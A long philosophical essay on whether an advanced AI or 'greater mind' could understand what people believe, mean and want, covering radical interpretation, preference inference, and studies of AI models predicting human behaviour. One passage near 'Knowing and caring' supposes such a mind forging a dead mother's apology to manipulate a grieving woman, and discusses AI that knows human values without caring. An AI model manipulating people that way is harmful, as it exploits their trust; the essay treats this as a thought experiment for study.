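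Doyle (2022), in *Free Will, Temporal Asymmetry, and Computational Undecidability*, proposes that a good test of free will is whether someone can do something Laplace's intelligence did not expect. Leo fails this test if the intelligence predicts him correctly without telling him, even though he would have defied any forecast he heard. He might reasonably feel that the ability to defy a forecast was the one he cared about.

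### Does understanding require prediction?

Scriven also argued that, quantum effects aside, we could in principle explain a choice exactly even if nobody could have predicted it. After Leo drinks his coffee, a friend can say that he did it to annoy the forecaster, and telling Leo this doesn't make it false. A choice can also be explicable but hard to predict when the person isn't contrary. If Ruth's reasons for speaking at the funeral had been almost as strong as her reasons for refusing, someone who understood her would have been unsure that morning what she would do. An acquaintance who felt certain she would refuse would have been right, but would have understood her less well.

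Still, it would be odd to say that someone understood Ruth if everything she did surprised him. Dennett observes that we can't predict exactly which shares a trader will buy or which words a politician will use, but that we can often be confident the trader won't buy utilities today or the politician will side with the unions. Understanding a person seems to require success at rough predictions like these, which leaves plenty of room for surprise.

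Successful prediction does not guarantee understanding. Dennett imagines astrologers who use astrology to predict correctly what certain people will do, but can offer only nonsense about why. "Having a good strategy is one thing; knowing why it works is another," he writes. Nozick's being, or a statistical model trained on records of behaviour, might be in the same position. From the being's record of predictions alone, we could not tell whether it knew people's reasons, calculated the motions of their particles, or used some sign that it could not explain.

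A more revealing question to ask it would be whether Ruth would have spoken at the funeral if her mother had apologised. Her mother might have apologised in a letter, by telephone, or by giving up the sale of the house without a word. These apologies have almost nothing in common physically. Dennett's Martians could calculate what would follow from any arrangement of particles, but they would not know which arrangements to try until they knew what an apology was. A mind that could answer many such questions about many different people would very probably have found the pattern the Martians missed. On Dennett's view, it would then know what Ruth believed and wanted, though it might still not know how she felt when no apology came.

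## Could it work out what we mean and what we value?

On Dennett's view, a mind that could say what Ruth would have done after any apology would know what she wanted from her mother. But some philosophers, and more recently some AI researchers, have argued that very different beliefs, meanings and wants can fit the same behaviour equally well. If they are right, a mind might predict everything Ruth does and says without being able to tell what she wants.

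*Radical interpretation* is working out what someone believes, wants and means from evidence that presupposes none of the three. A traveller with a phrase book is not doing this, because the book already gives the meanings of the local words.

### Karl and the mighty knower

In *Radical Interpretation* (1974), David Lewis supposes that we know every physical fact about a man named Karl, including how he moves, what light and sound reach him, the mass and charge of every particle in him, and how all this would have differed in other circumstances. We know nothing about his mind. We have to work out from the physical facts what he believes and wants and what his sentences mean, without assuming that he speaks English.

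Lewis sometimes puts a "mighty knower" with unlimited memory and intelligence in our place. This knower starts with the physical facts that Laplace's intelligence has and must work out the beliefs and desires that Dennett's Earthling relies on. Lewis's real question is what makes it true that Karl believes one thing and not another. He assumes that two physically identical men could not differ in what they believed, wanted or meant. So if the physical facts leave some of Karl's beliefs open, there is nothing more about them for the mighty knower to find out.

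The knower also needs to know what a belief is. Lewis thinks that words like "belief" and "desire" get their meaning from platitudes about people that everyone accepts, and he organises these into six principles:

1. Charity: Karl believes what he ought to believe and wants what he ought to want.
2. Rationalization: his beliefs and desires give him good reasons for what he does.
3. Truthfulness: he and the people he talks to try to say only what is true, and expect this of one another.
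4. Generativity: the meanings of his sentences follow from a finite and preferably simple set of rules.
5. Manifestation: unless he has a reason to deceive, he is disposed to say what he believes.
6. Triangle: his beliefs and desires are the same whether we state them in his language or in ours.

Lewis admits that "ought" in the first principle means "ought in our opinion", and asks whether we should instead go by an opinion we don't hold. But he makes allowances for Karl's life. Roughly, applying our way of learning from evidence to what Karl has seen should lead to his beliefs, and combining our basic values with those beliefs should lead to his desires. The match is only approximate because upbringing changes people. Karl may have learned to like raw eel, for example.

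A greater mind couldn't safely rely on its own opinions to interpret a human. One of Shanahan's splitting and merging creatures might assume that Karl had no fear of ceasing to exist, and would then need another explanation of why he wears a seat belt. To interpret him well, it would have to go by what humans find sensible. Any human adult already knows Lewis's platitudes, but a mind from elsewhere would have to learn them, and it is not obvious that physical facts alone would be enough.

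Lewis prefers to work out Karl's beliefs and desires first, treating his speech as one more thing his body does, and then his language. Suppose Karl and his neighbours want to shout "Ionlay!" only when a lion is present, believe there is a lion when they hear it, and expect all this of one another. Then "Ionlay!" means that a lion is present. The mighty knower could also skip these stages and try every combination of beliefs, desires and meanings to see which fit.

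Lewis later decided that he should not have considered Karl on his own. In *Postscripts to "Radical Interpretation"* (1983), he compares Karl to a pocket calculator. In a certain model of calculator, one state of the circuits counts as storing a particular number in register 17 because of what that state normally does. In a defective calculator the same state may do something else, but we still say that the number is in the register, because we interpret the model as a whole. Similarly, Karl might want fame even if nothing he does suggests it, provided he is in the state that counts as wanting fame in most humans.

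So a mind that had never come across any human but Ruth might misread her, however closely it studied her. The bereavement counsellor had the opposite problem on her first morning, when she knew people like Ruth but didn't know Ruth.

### Rabbits and parts of rabbits

The American philosopher W. V. O. Quine thought that no amount of evidence would settle what a person's words mean. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Indeterminacy of Translation and Radical Interpretation* sets out his best-known example. A translator meets a man whose language nobody outside his tribe knows. A rabbit runs past and the man says, "Gavagai." The translator guesses that this means "rabbit" and tests her guess by saying "Gavagai?" when she sees other rabbits, and then an owl. He agrees about the rabbits and disagrees about the owl.

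A second translator guesses that "gavagai" means "undetached rabbit part". He gets the same results, because wherever there is a rabbit there are also parts of one. He might point to the ear and then the foot, and ask whether this gavagai is the same as that one. If the man says yes, he seems to mean the whole rabbit. But the words the translator takes to mean "is the same as" might mean "is part of the same rabbit as", and then the man would say yes even if he meant parts.

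Quine concluded that there is no fact about which translation is right. The linguist Noam Chomsky objected that every theory goes beyond its evidence, yet we don't conclude that there are no facts about trees. Quine replied that translation is different, because both translations would fit even a complete theory of nature. If he is right, a greater mind that couldn't choose between rabbits and rabbit parts would not be missing any fact about which translation is correct.

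But the only evidence Quine allowed the translator was what people are disposed to say and do in circumstances that others can observe. Lewis's knower can also use facts about Karl's brain. Quine's critics also point out that his conclusion applies to everyone's own words. When Ruth says that a rabbit is eating her lettuces, she seems to know that she means a rabbit, and it is hard to accept that there is no fact for her to know. Lewis conceded that the meanings of whole sentences do not settle the meanings of their words, but he thought it much less credible that Karl's beliefs and desires could be unsettled in the same way.

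In practice the translator writes down "rabbit", because she assumes that the man sees the world much as she does. Quine used the name *principle of charity* for the rule that a translation is probably wrong if it makes someone say very silly things. Davidson extended the principle to a broader problem. A person accepts a sentence partly because of what it means and partly because of what she believes, so an interpreter who can observe only which sentences she accepts has to infer both at once. Davidson's interpreter starts by assuming that most of her beliefs are intelligible given her situation. If it is raining and she says "Es regnet", he assumes that she believes it is raining, and he can then begin to work out what the words mean.

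This still leaves some choices open. Suppose a woman often calls things "blue" that most people call "green", including emeralds. An interpreter can decide that she means green and is right about emeralds, or that she means blue and is wrong about them. Davidson thought either would do, provided the interpreter stuck to it, just as we can give a temperature in Fahrenheit or centigrade. Unlike Quine, he did not conclude that there were no facts about meaning. So two greater minds could describe us differently and both be right.

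### An interpreter with no false beliefs

Davidson also used an imaginary greater mind to argue that nobody could be wrong about nearly everything. "There is nothing absurd in the idea of an omniscient interpreter," he wrote, in a passage that Reynolds (1993), in *Skeptical hypotheses and 'omniscient' interpreters*, quotes and defends. The argument goes roughly like this:

1. There could be an interpreter who is omniscient, so that all her beliefs are true.
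2. She would interpret people as the rest of us do, on the basis of her own beliefs.
3. Anyone who interprets in this way has to agree with most of the beliefs she attributes, or she could not make sense of them.
4. So most of the beliefs that the omniscient interpreter attributed to someone would be true.
5. She would interpret people correctly, so she could never find anyone who was massively mistaken.
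6. So massive error about the world is impossible.

Davidson was arguing against sceptics who suggest that all our experience might be an illusion. If he is right, there is also a limit on what a greater mind could discover about us. It might know much that we don't and correct us on many points, but it could not correctly conclude that we were wrong about almost everything.

Reynolds reports that Foley and Fumerton (1985), in *Davidson's theism?*, object that the argument shows only what an omniscient interpreter would think of us if one existed. The nearest possible world with such a being may be very different from ours, so people's beliefs might be mostly true there and mostly false here. Similarly, if every room had a perfect lie detector, most of what people said indoors might be true, but that tells us very little about how honest they are now.

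Reynolds answers by choosing the imaginary world more carefully. Apart from whatever it takes to fit an omniscient interpreter in, it has to match our world in every fact that isn't about what people believe, want or mean, even if it isn't the nearest world with such an interpreter. It might need different laws of nature to let her observe everything without disturbing it. If the other facts determine what people believe, as Lewis also assumed, then people have the same beliefs in both worlds, and since the worlds are so alike, beliefs that are mostly true in hers are mostly true in ours. This seems to meet the objection if such a world is possible, which Reynolds lists as one of the argument's two controversial premises.

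Reynolds defends step 3, the other controversial premise, by asking what it would be like to find someone massively wrong about clouds. A man who has no idea what clouds are made of still knows that they bring rain and shade, and that he can't hit one with a stone. If we interpreted him as also denying that clouds appear in the sky or have irregular shapes, we would have very little reason to think that his beliefs were about clouds. To attribute the ordinary beliefs to him, we need to have them ourselves. A greater mind would therefore have to share a great many of our most ordinary beliefs to interpret us, so Davidson's argument supports a modest version of the like-knows-like principle.

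However, an omniscient being might not need to interpret us as we interpret one another. If it knew exactly how things looked to Ruth, as Zagzebski's omnisubjective God does, it might know her beliefs from her experience without first asking what caused them. Then it could discover that a brain in a vat, with experiences just like Ruth's, was wrong about nearly everything.

Reynolds replies with a story about aliens who raise copies of humans in empty space. They send the right light to each copy's eyes and put food into its throat when it makes eating movements, so from the skin inwards its life is exactly like that of its twin on Earth. Reynolds thinks that the copy is not deluded, though it seems pathetically so, because it has spent its life adjusting to what the aliens send, and it goes hungry or gets hurt when it responds wrongly. On this view, the copy's beliefs are about its real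 surroundings, although it uses our words for them. Readers who find this hard to believe have some reason to doubt step 3, at least for a mind that can see our experience directly.

### The man who ate the cake

Charity works best for beliefs about things the interpreter and the speaker can both see, such as rabbits and rain. It is harder to apply to what people want, because they often act against their own wishes. A man who resolves on Monday to diet may eat cake on Friday. Most people would say that he wanted to be healthy and gave in to temptation, but it is less clear how a greater mind would reach that conclusion from his behaviour.

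AI researchers have studied this problem because they would like machines to learn what people want by watching them, which they call inverse reinforcement learning. *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* (Armstrong and Mindermann, 2017) describes a person with three mathematical objects. A *reward function*, *R*, gives a number for how much the person wants each action in each situation. A *policy*, *π*, gives what the person actually does in each situation. A *planner*, *p*, turns a reward function into a policy, so that *p(R) = π*. The planner contains all the person's good sense and weaknesses.

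An observer sees only the policy and has to split it into a planner and a reward. Armstrong and Mindermann make this as easy as possible by assuming the observer already knows the whole policy, including what Martin would do in situations that never arise. Here are five ways to split Martin's week. Each scores dieting and cake and gives a rule for choosing between them.

| What Martin wants | How he chooses | Monday | Friday |
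|---|---|---|---|
| Health is worth 10 and cake 3 | Takes the higher score, but multiplies the cake's by 4 when it is in front of him | 10 against 3: resolves to diet | 10 against 12: eats cake |
| Health is worth −10 and cake −3 | Takes the lower score, with the same multiplication | −10 against −3: resolves to diet | −10 against −12: eats cake |
| Resolving on Monday and eating on Friday are worth 1 each, and anything else 0 | Takes the higher score | 1 against 0: resolves to diet | 0 against 1: eats cake |
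| Resolving on Monday and eating on Friday are worth −1 each, and anything else 0 | Takes the lower score | −1 against 0: resolves to diet | 0 against −1: eats cake |
| Nothing | Resolves on Monday and eats on Friday, whatever he wants | Resolves to diet | Eats cake |

The first row is the ordinary story about temptation. In the second, Martin wants to ruin his health and dislikes cake, but he always aims at what he wants least. In the third, he is perfectly rational and does exactly what he wants on both days, and in the fourth he does exactly what he doesn't want. In the last row he has no wants, and the behaviour is built into him.

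The second row works because of how Armstrong and Mindermann define the negative of a planner. The planner −*p* takes any reward, reverses its sign, and then does what *p* would do. Given −*R*, it therefore produces the same policy as *p* given *R*, because the two minus signs cancel. They also prove that any reward can be paired with any behaviour by choosing a suitable planner, so there is a planner that would produce exactly Martin's week from a passion for collecting stamps.

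More evidence from behaviour doesn't help. On Saturday Martin says, "I wish I hadn't eaten that." Saying this is also behaviour, so it doesn't favour the first row. We can add to the third row that he likes saying such things, and to the last that the sentence is built in too. Treating his regret as sincere already assumes something like Lewis's principle of manifestation.

The choice matters a great deal if the observer means to help. A helper who believed the first row would hide the cake, while one who believed the second would try to make Martin ill. Armstrong and Mindermann apply an earlier theorem by Tom Everitt and colleagues to such a helper. The helper's *regret* is how much worse it does than it could have done, measured by the reward the person really has. Whatever the helper does, its regret would be at least half the greatest possible under some possible reward.

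### Why the simplest explanation may be wrong

When many theories fit the data, scientists usually prefer the simplest, a rule known as Occam's razor. One might expect this rule to exclude the last row of the table, which seems like a cheat because it explains Martin's behaviour by listing it.

Armstrong and Mindermann measure how simple something is as Legg did, by the length of the shortest computer program that produces it. The simplest explanation of Martin's behaviour, whatever it is, consists of a planner and a reward, and running the planner on the reward gives his policy. A few more lines of code then turn that policy into the third, fourth or fifth row, so each of these is at most a few lines longer than the simplest explanation. The second row is the first with two minus signs added. So even if the ordinary story were the simplest, it would be only a few lines shorter than the others.

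They also argue that the true explanation is probably much longer than the bad ones, because it contains information that the behaviour doesn't, including which of Martin's acts were mistakes and how big each one was. People's mistakes are complicated. In one experiment, thinking about the last digits of their social security numbers changed how much people would pay for goods, and the effect seemed stronger for chocolate than for wine. A full account of someone's wants would have to separate out thousands of such effects.

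Armstrong and Mindermann conjecture this last part but can't prove it, because nobody has precisely defined a reasonable explanation. They say such a definition would probably solve the problem. The length of a program also depends on its language, and someone could invent a language in which the true account of Martin was a single character. Their results apply to languages in which steps such as adding a minus sign are short, as they are in ordinary programming languages.

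A greater mind might be able to look inside Martin's head as well as watch him. This would help with some rows. For example, if his brain weighs up health and pleasure instead of consulting a list, the last row is false of him. But it wouldn't obviously help with the second row, because nothing in the activity of his brain cells marks whether he wants what he is pursuing. The same activity could occur if he had the opposite wants and a planner that got everything backwards.

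Dennett and Lewis would probably say that the second row isn't a real possibility. On their view, what someone wants is roughly what it makes sense to see them as pursuing, so it would be contradictory to say that a man reliably pursued only what he didn't want. That seems right about the word "want". If so, an observer who takes the second row seriously hasn't understood what wanting is, and learning more facts about Martin wouldn't correct the mistake.

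### Breaking the tie

Interpreting the behaviour requires further assumptions. Armstrong and Mindermann call these *normative assumptions*, because they concern what people are likely to want and what counts as acting roughly sensibly. Lewis's first two principles, charity and rationalization, are examples. Charity rules out the second row, since we would not want to ruin our health in Martin's place. It also counts against the third, because few people want to make a resolution for its own sake. Rationalization rules out the last row, which gives Martin no reason for anything.

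Many AI researchers have assumed that people are *noisily rational*, meaning they usually choose what is best for them and slip at random. This assumption rules out a man who always aims at what he wants least. But if Martin eats the cake every Friday, random slips are a poor explanation, and a machine using this assumption would conclude that he prefers cake to health. Owain Evans and colleagues instead gave their program particular weaknesses to look for, such as giving too much weight to the near future, and had it infer both a person's weakness and what the person wants. Such a program could arrive at the first row, but it could still misread a person whose weakness was not on its list.

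Later work has not overturned the result. Its central part is a proof, so later work could only get around it by adding assumptions. In 2019, Rohin Shah and colleagues tried a weaker assumption. Their program began with a nearly rational planner and adjusted it to fit the behaviour of an agent that made systematic mistakes. In 2023, Joar Skalse and Alessandro Abate worked out how far people can depart from the standard assumptions before a machine relying on those assumptions misjudges what people want. This helps in choosing assumptions, but nobody has shown how to do without them.

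The proof applies to human observers too, but we judge what other people want all the time and often agree. Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that we must share assumptions we didn't learn from observation. That seems right for the main outlines, since nobody who knew Martin would suggest the second row. We agree much less about details. Armstrong and Mindermann cite a study in which Americans and Indians gave systematically different explanations of the same behaviour, and another in which people disagreed about which choice in a gamble was rational and sometimes changed their minds after hearing an argument. Martin's sister might say that he wants to be healthy but is weak, while his oldest friend might say that he has always preferred cake and that Monday's resolution was a passing mood.

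Lewis wrote that if anyone proved his constraints allowed two perfect solutions, this would show only that we had not yet found all the constraints. But he also accepted that there might be no perfect solution, and gave the confused desires of a compulsive thief as a possible example. Martin may be another example. The principle of rationalization requires a good reason for Friday's cake, while the principle of charity favours the view that he wants to be healthy, and his sister and his friend weigh the two principles differently. If nothing about Martin favours one of their interpretations over the other, the mighty knower couldn't decide between them either.

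A greater mind could get our assumptions in various ways. Its designers might build them in, or it might learn from our conversation that people say "he gave in" about men like Martin. Conversation would only teach it more about behaviour, in this case what people say about one another, so it would still have to assume that these judgments are mostly true. This is a small and natural assumption, and a mind that made it would not need to work out a theory of human weakness from nothing. But it would also inherit our disagreements and mistakes.

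### What would the ants want?

Even if a greater mind gets past all this and knows what Martin and Ruth want, it may not know how they would want it to use abilities that only it has. In *What Would It Look Like to Align Humans with Ants?*, the computer scientist Vincent Conitzer considers a superintelligent AI with options no human could imagine. Since he can't give examples of those options, he imagines humans who serve ants and writes short memoirs for them.

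In the first memoir, the humans do what the ants understand, such as building bridges and spearing anteaters. They have never studied disease, so when one arrives, the colonies die. In the second, the humans have more freedom and get their satisfaction from killing anteaters, so they farm anteaters to kill more of them. The ants could not have foreseen this, and nobody can explain it to them, because they have no concept of a farm. In others, the humans discover that a fungus is killing the ants, but they may only give the ants information, or only do things an ant would recognise, such as steering an infected ant away from its nest. They aren't allowed to make a fungicide, and many colonies collapse.

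The fungicide example doesn't really show that the humans can't know what the ants want. If ants want anything, they presumably want not to die, and a fungicide is a new way to keep them alive. A mother in the year 1300 had no concept of an antibiotic, but we can be confident she would have wanted one for a child with a fever. Similarly, a parent knows a four-month-old would be better off vaccinated.

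By the seventh memoir, the humans have a Council for the Determination of Counterfactual Ant Preferences, which tries to work out what ants would want if they understood what humans understand. After some controversy, it has decided that certain ants would like to travel at close to the speed of light, so that time passes more slowly for them and they can watch other colonies develop. The humans are no longer just finding new ways to give the ants what they already want, because an ant has no view about relativity, and any creature that did would be very unlike an ant. Conitzer doubts that the question of what the ants would want has an answer. The Council might fall back on giving them as much pleasure and as little pain as possible, but he thinks this would reflect the Council's idea of what is good for ants more than the ants' own.

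We can't give an example that is beyond our own concepts, but we can give one that comes close. Suppose Ruth has often said that she would give anything to talk to her mother again, and a greater mind could make a woman with her mother's body, voice and memories. It is unclear whether this is what Ruth wants, because nobody has yet had to decide whether such a woman would count as her mother. Still, someone could describe the offer to Ruth, and she could think it over. The Council can't consult the ants in this way. A greater mind might be able to consult us about some of its options but not others.

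Conitzer considers whether humans could always come to understand the options, given enough time and help. If so, we would not be like the ants, and a greater mind could ask us. He thinks there is some evidence that we could not, since after a century physicists still have little intuitive grasp of quantum mechanics. But by Vlerick and Boudry's distinction, we can represent quantum mechanics accurately without finding it intuitive, and that may be enough to have a preference about what someone does with it.

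### Knowing and caring

In all the memoirs the humans want to serve the ants. Conitzer treats whether a superintelligent AI would want to follow our instructions as separate from whether it could make sense of them, and sets the first question aside. Writers on AI alignment, the attempt to make AI act as people would want it to, have often drawn this distinction. Nick Bostrom's orthogonality thesis is that more or less any level of intelligence could be combined with more or less any final goal. In a 2013 essay titled "The genie knows, but doesn't care", Rob Bensinger argued that a machine clever enough to understand our values would act on them only if its makers had managed to give it that goal.

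Some moral philosophers hold that nobody can really see that something is right without being at least somewhat inclined to do it, which is a reason to doubt that knowing and caring are so separate. Conitzer says that if there are facts about right and wrong, a superintelligent AI would be more likely than we are to discover them, and might then also be inclined to act on them. But he notes that what is right might not be good for us, and could in principle include letting humanity gradually die out. The argument also concerns knowledge of what is right, whereas knowing what Ruth values is knowledge about Ruth. There is much less reason to think that such knowledge would incline anyone to act on it.

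Interpreting people requires some sympathy with their values, if Lewis is right about charity. The interpreter has to see what could be attractive about the things people want. But it can do this temporarily, as a historian with no religion can when working out why a monk gave up his inheritance.

Caring without knowledge is also possible. The humans in Conitzer's first memoir would die for the ants but have no idea what is killing them. In Ruth's case, a kind neighbour might keep telling her how proud of her mother she must be. But a fraudster who had read her letters would know that she wanted an apology more than anything. He could forge one in her mother's handwriting, with the right joke in it, and then ask her for money. A greater mind that understood her as well as he did could write the same letter, and whether it sent the letter would depend on what it wanted from her.

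## How well do present AI systems know people?

To fool Ruth, the fraudster had to know what she in particular wanted. Researchers have begun to measure how much AI systems know about people by comparing what the systems predict or write with what real people chose, answered or felt. These tests measure a system's knowledge of people directly, so it matters little here whether any present system counts as a greater mind.

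A score on such a test means little unless we compare it with the score of someone who knows only what people are generally like. A stranger who says that Ruth owns a kettle is probably right, but he would say the same of anyone.

### Ten million choices

In *Centaur* (2024), Binz, Akata and colleagues retrained Meta's language model Llama to predict what people do in psychology experiments. They wrote out 160 experiments in ordinary English, including more than ten million choices by about 60,000 participants. A transcript might record which of two slot machines a participant played, what it paid, and which she played next. They trained the new model, also named Centaur, on data from nine tenths of the participants and tested it on the rest. *Nature* published the final version of the paper as *A foundation model to predict and capture human cognition* (2025).

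The test measured how much probability Centaur gave to the choices that new participants made. The average was about 64 percent, converted from the logarithms in the preprint. It was about 57 percent for models that psychologists had designed for particular experiments, and 56 percent for Llama before the retraining. Centaur predicted choices better than the psychologists' models in all but one of the comparisons. It also did better than they did on changed versions of familiar experiments, one with magic carpets instead of spaceships and another with a third slot machine.

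These results show that Centaur can predict what people will do when its only data about them is their earlier behavior in the experiment, but they don't show whether it has any understanding of what those people were trying to do.

### Does Centaur follow the experiment?

People in experiments often repeat themselves, so a program might predict their next choice from their previous ones alone. In *Can Centaur truly simulate human cognition?*, Liu and Ding (2025) tested this on the four tasks where Centaur had done best. Centaur still beat the psychologists' models on all four when they deleted the instructions, and on two when they deleted everything except the keys that participants had pressed. It also kept predicting the participants better than those models did when Liu and Ding replaced the instructions with an order to always answer J. They concluded that Centaur relies on superficial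 statistical cues and does not truly understand instructions.

The order to answer J seems weaker evidence than the rest. The participants never received it, and the transcripts showed them pressing other keys. A sensible person predicting the next key would have decided that they were ignoring the order, and ignored it too. The result with key presses alone is more worrying, because nothing was left in the transcript to understand. Still, Centaur did worse after each of these changes than with the full transcript, so it must have been using some of what Liu and Ding removed.

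Oh and Gobet (2026), in *Small Foundation Models of Human Cognition and Behaviour*, tested how much models of this kind use the content of a task. They trained fourteen smaller models on the same data, then blanked out what participants saw and what happened after each choice, leaving only the choices and the layout of the transcript. Across 27 experiments, this erased about 76 percent of what the models had learned and pushed their performance below chance, so such models do use the content of the task.

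But Oh and Gobet also found that a model with 0.6 billion parameters predicted new participants as accurately as their copy of Centaur, which has 70 billion. The smaller model presumably knows much less about the world, so predicting people in familiar experiments may not take much knowledge of people. On 18 unfamiliar experiments, the larger models were clearly better.

Centaur has another problem when it has to act like a person rather than predict a person's next move. Namazova, Brondetta and colleagues (2025), in *Not Yet AlphaFold for the Mind*, used a game with two slot machines, one paying out 80 percent of the time and the other 20 percent. The payout rates swap after fifty turns, and people usually notice within several turns and switch machines. A program that always predicts that a person will repeat their last choice will be right on almost every turn, but if it plays the game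 itself, it will stay with the wrong machine after the swap.

Centaur predicted choices in this game better than Llama did. But when Namazova and colleagues let it play by itself, it adapted to the swap less well than Llama, and in some runs it never adapted. In another game, people explore more when they have more turns left to use what they learn, but Centaur did not show this pattern. Binz and colleagues had reported that, in the same game, Centaur explored about as much as people do. The two teams measured exploration differently, so both reports may be accurate, but then whether Centaur explores like people depends on how exploration is measured.

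Even a perfect imitation of human choices would not tell us why people make them. The critique *Centaur: A model without a theory* argues that "successful prediction does not imply successful explanation." *Taming the Centaur(s) with LAPITHS* (2026) objects to treating a good match with human behaviour as a sign that a model works as human minds do. Oh and Gobet, who build such models, say the models "explain nothing about how a choice is generated" and are useful mainly for estimating how predictable people are.

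The language model Centaur doesn't explain the choices it predicts, but it can help researchers find an explanation. In one experiment, people chose between two products that four experts, some more reliable than others, had each rated good or bad. A second language model suggested that people count the good ratings and use the most reliable expert only to break a tie. This theory predicted the choices better than the theories in the original study, but not as well as Centaur. The researchers then looked at the choices that only Centaur had predicted and found that people had picked the product with fewer good ratings because a more reliable expert liked it. A revised theory that weighed both the number of good ratings and the experts' reliability predicted the choices as well as Centaur did, and it also described how people might have made them.

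In *Sparks of In Silico Cognitive Science* (2026), an AI system designed experiments, ran them on participants simulated by Centaur, and formed theories from the results. The paper reports that such theories can also hold for real people, based on ten human experiments that the system had not used. Together, the two programs may be able to find out something about why people choose as they do, even if the one that predicts best has no theory.

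### A crowd and one person

Predicting each person's answer as accurately as possible can conflict with describing the population accurately. Suppose 60 percent of the people in a town would answer yes to a question, and you know nothing else about them. If you guess that everyone will say yes, you will be right about 60 percent of them, but you will have described a town where nobody disagrees. If you guess yes for a random 60 percent and no for the rest, you will have described the town correctly, but you will be right about only 52 percent of the people in it.

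*BehaviorBench* (Huang, Xie and colleagues, 2026) found a similar conflict when it tested 20 models, including Claude Opus 5, on tasks such as predicting moves in economic games and answers to a personality questionnaire. General-purpose models were better at predicting the average but underestimated how much people differ. Models trained specially on human behaviour reflected more of this variation but were often worse at predicting individuals.

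*Using AI to Simulate the Behaviour of European Populations* (2026) describes a system that predicted the answers of groups quite well without interviews or individual training records. It got the direction of differences between groups right 84 percent of the time, compared with 77 percent for a statistical model based on demographics. On questions the researchers had held back, about 4.5 percent of respondents would have had to change their answers to match its prediction. Using the national figure for every group gave an error of about 5.6 percent, so the system's advantage was small. Such a system might predict how widows in Portugal answer a question without giving any information about a particular widow.

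*AI Simulations Grounded in Rich Self-Reports Increase Accuracy and Reduce Distortion* (Park, Zou and colleagues, 2024) describes the best-known attempt to simulate particular people. An AI system interviewed 1,052 American adults for about two hours each, asking for their life stories and views on society. The participants also answered survey questions and played games for real money. A language model then had to answer further questions as each person would.

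Simulations based on the interviews became known for being 85 percent as accurate as the participants themselves. People don't always give the same answer twice, so Park and colleagues asked everyone the same questions again two weeks later and compared the simulations' accuracy with how often people repeated their own answers. The researchers have since revised the study and now use Claude Opus 5.5. The table shows how often each method gave a person's actual answer to questions from the General Social Survey, a long-running American questionnaire.

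| Basis of the prediction | Correct answers |
|---|---|
| Random guessing | 35% |
| The most common answer, for everyone | 59.3% |
| A paragraph the person wrote about themselves | 59.7% |
| Demographic facts, such as age and race | 60.4% |
| The person's answers to other survey questions | 69.3% |
| The interview | 69.4% |
| The interview and the survey answers | 72.8% |
| The person's own answers two weeks later | 79.5% |

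The 85 percent figure is less impressive than it sounds, because giving everyone the most common answer would be about 75 percent as accurate as the participants themselves. Using demographic facts raises that baseline by only about one percentage point. Using the interview raises it by about ten, and that gain does seem to come from knowledge of the individual.

Some of this knowledge is very simple. Park and colleagues estimate that the interviews directly stated the answers to about one question in ten and gave the model evidence to infer the answers to about four more. For example, someone who mentions being a student probably has no boss. A conventional statistical program scored 72.6 percent without the interviews. It had learned only which answers tend to go together, from other participants' answers to the same questions. The language model did about as well, though it had not seen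 how other people answered the test questions.

The interviews did not help predict what people did with money. In one game, a player decides how much of a sum to share with a stranger. On a scale from 0 to 1, the simulations' average error over five such games was between 0.27 and 0.29, while predicting the average choice for everyone gave an error of 0.28. The participants' own choices two weeks later differed from their original ones by 0.21. Park and colleagues suggest that interviews may reveal how people see themselves but not how this affects what they do when there is something to gain.

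They also found that the simulated players came closer than real people to making the choices that would earn the most money, much as the strong chess player no longer expects beginners' mistakes. The way companies train AI systems may contribute to the problem. *Post-training makes large language models less human-like* (2026) compared raw language models, which have only learned to predict text, with versions trained further to be useful assistants. The further training made models of different types and sizes worse at matching human behaviour. Some of this training rewards correct answers, which real people often don't give.

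Other researchers have had less success with individuals. *Digital Twins as Funhouse Mirrors* (2025) tested simulations of particular people, commonly called digital twins, on a wide range of new questions and scored each answer by how close it came to the person's own. Twins with detailed information about the person scored 0.748, while those with only demographic information scored 0.746, a difference that could easily be chance. Random answers scored 0.629. The twins with detailed information were somewhat better at capturing how people differed from one another, but the average correlation between their answers and the people's own was only about 0.2, where 1 would be perfect.

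These results may not conflict with those of Park and colleagues. Many of Park and colleagues' test questions were about attitudes that people had also discussed in the interview or shown in the survey. The digital twins had to predict responses to situations less like anything in their data. Someone who had heard Ruth talk for two hours about the family house might know how she votes but not how she would treat a stranger who cheated her.

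### What does she think is in the bag?

Predicting a choice is different from saying what someone believes, and psychologists have a standard way to test the ability to identify beliefs. In one version, a woman finds a bag full of popcorn labeled "chocolate". She has never seen the bag before and can't see inside it. To answer correctly that the woman believes it contains chocolate, a test-taker has to keep her belief separate from the truth. Children usually learn to do this at around four.

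In 2024 the psychologist Michal Kosinski published results for language models on 40 tasks of this kind. Each task had eight versions, including some where the person knew the truth and some where the contents and the label were swapped. A model had to get all eight right to solve the task. GPT-4 solved 75 percent of the tasks, about as many as six-year-olds do. Earlier models solved few or none.

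Another psychologist, Tomer Ullman, had shown in 2023 how easily such results can mislead. He told a language model that the bag was transparent, so the woman could see the popcorn, but the model still answered that she thought the bag was full of chocolate. It had apparently given the usual answer to a familiar puzzle without working out what she could see.

James Strachan and colleagues compared models with 1,907 people in 2024 on a wider set of tests, including hints, irony and social blunders. GPT-4 did at least as well as people on most of the tests but did badly on blunders. In a typical blunder story, a visitor criticises curtains that her host has just put up. When asked whether the visitor knew the curtains were new, GPT-4 tended to say that the story didn't give enough information. It answered correctly when the researchers asked whether it was more likely that she knew or that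 she didn't. So it could make the inference but tended not to give it as a definite answer. Neither right nor wrong answers on such a test always show whether a model has understood the character.

Models also do well on tests about emotion. In 2025 Katja Schlegel and colleagues gave six language models five standard tests of emotional intelligence, which ask, for example, what someone in a short story probably feels or what would calm her down. The models averaged 81 percent, while people had averaged 56.

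Researchers disagree about what these scores measure. A sceptic can say that the models learned from writing that contains thousands of similar stories, and that they failed when Ullman changed the story by making the bag transparent. But children also learn about belief from stories and conversation, and we credit them with understanding once they can handle new cases. On Dennett's view, a system that kept giving the right answers however the story changed would know what the woman believed. The dispute is therefore partly about how varied the tests are. Newer models may well cope with the transparent bag, but it would take a great many unexpected variations to show that they weren't relying on some other shortcut.

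All of this concerns the minds of characters who exist only in a few sentences, and those sentences contain everything relevant. In life, much of the difficulty is knowing what is relevant. Someone might answer every question about the bag and the curtains correctly, yet have no idea that a bank would make Ruth cry.

### Thirty-seven claims

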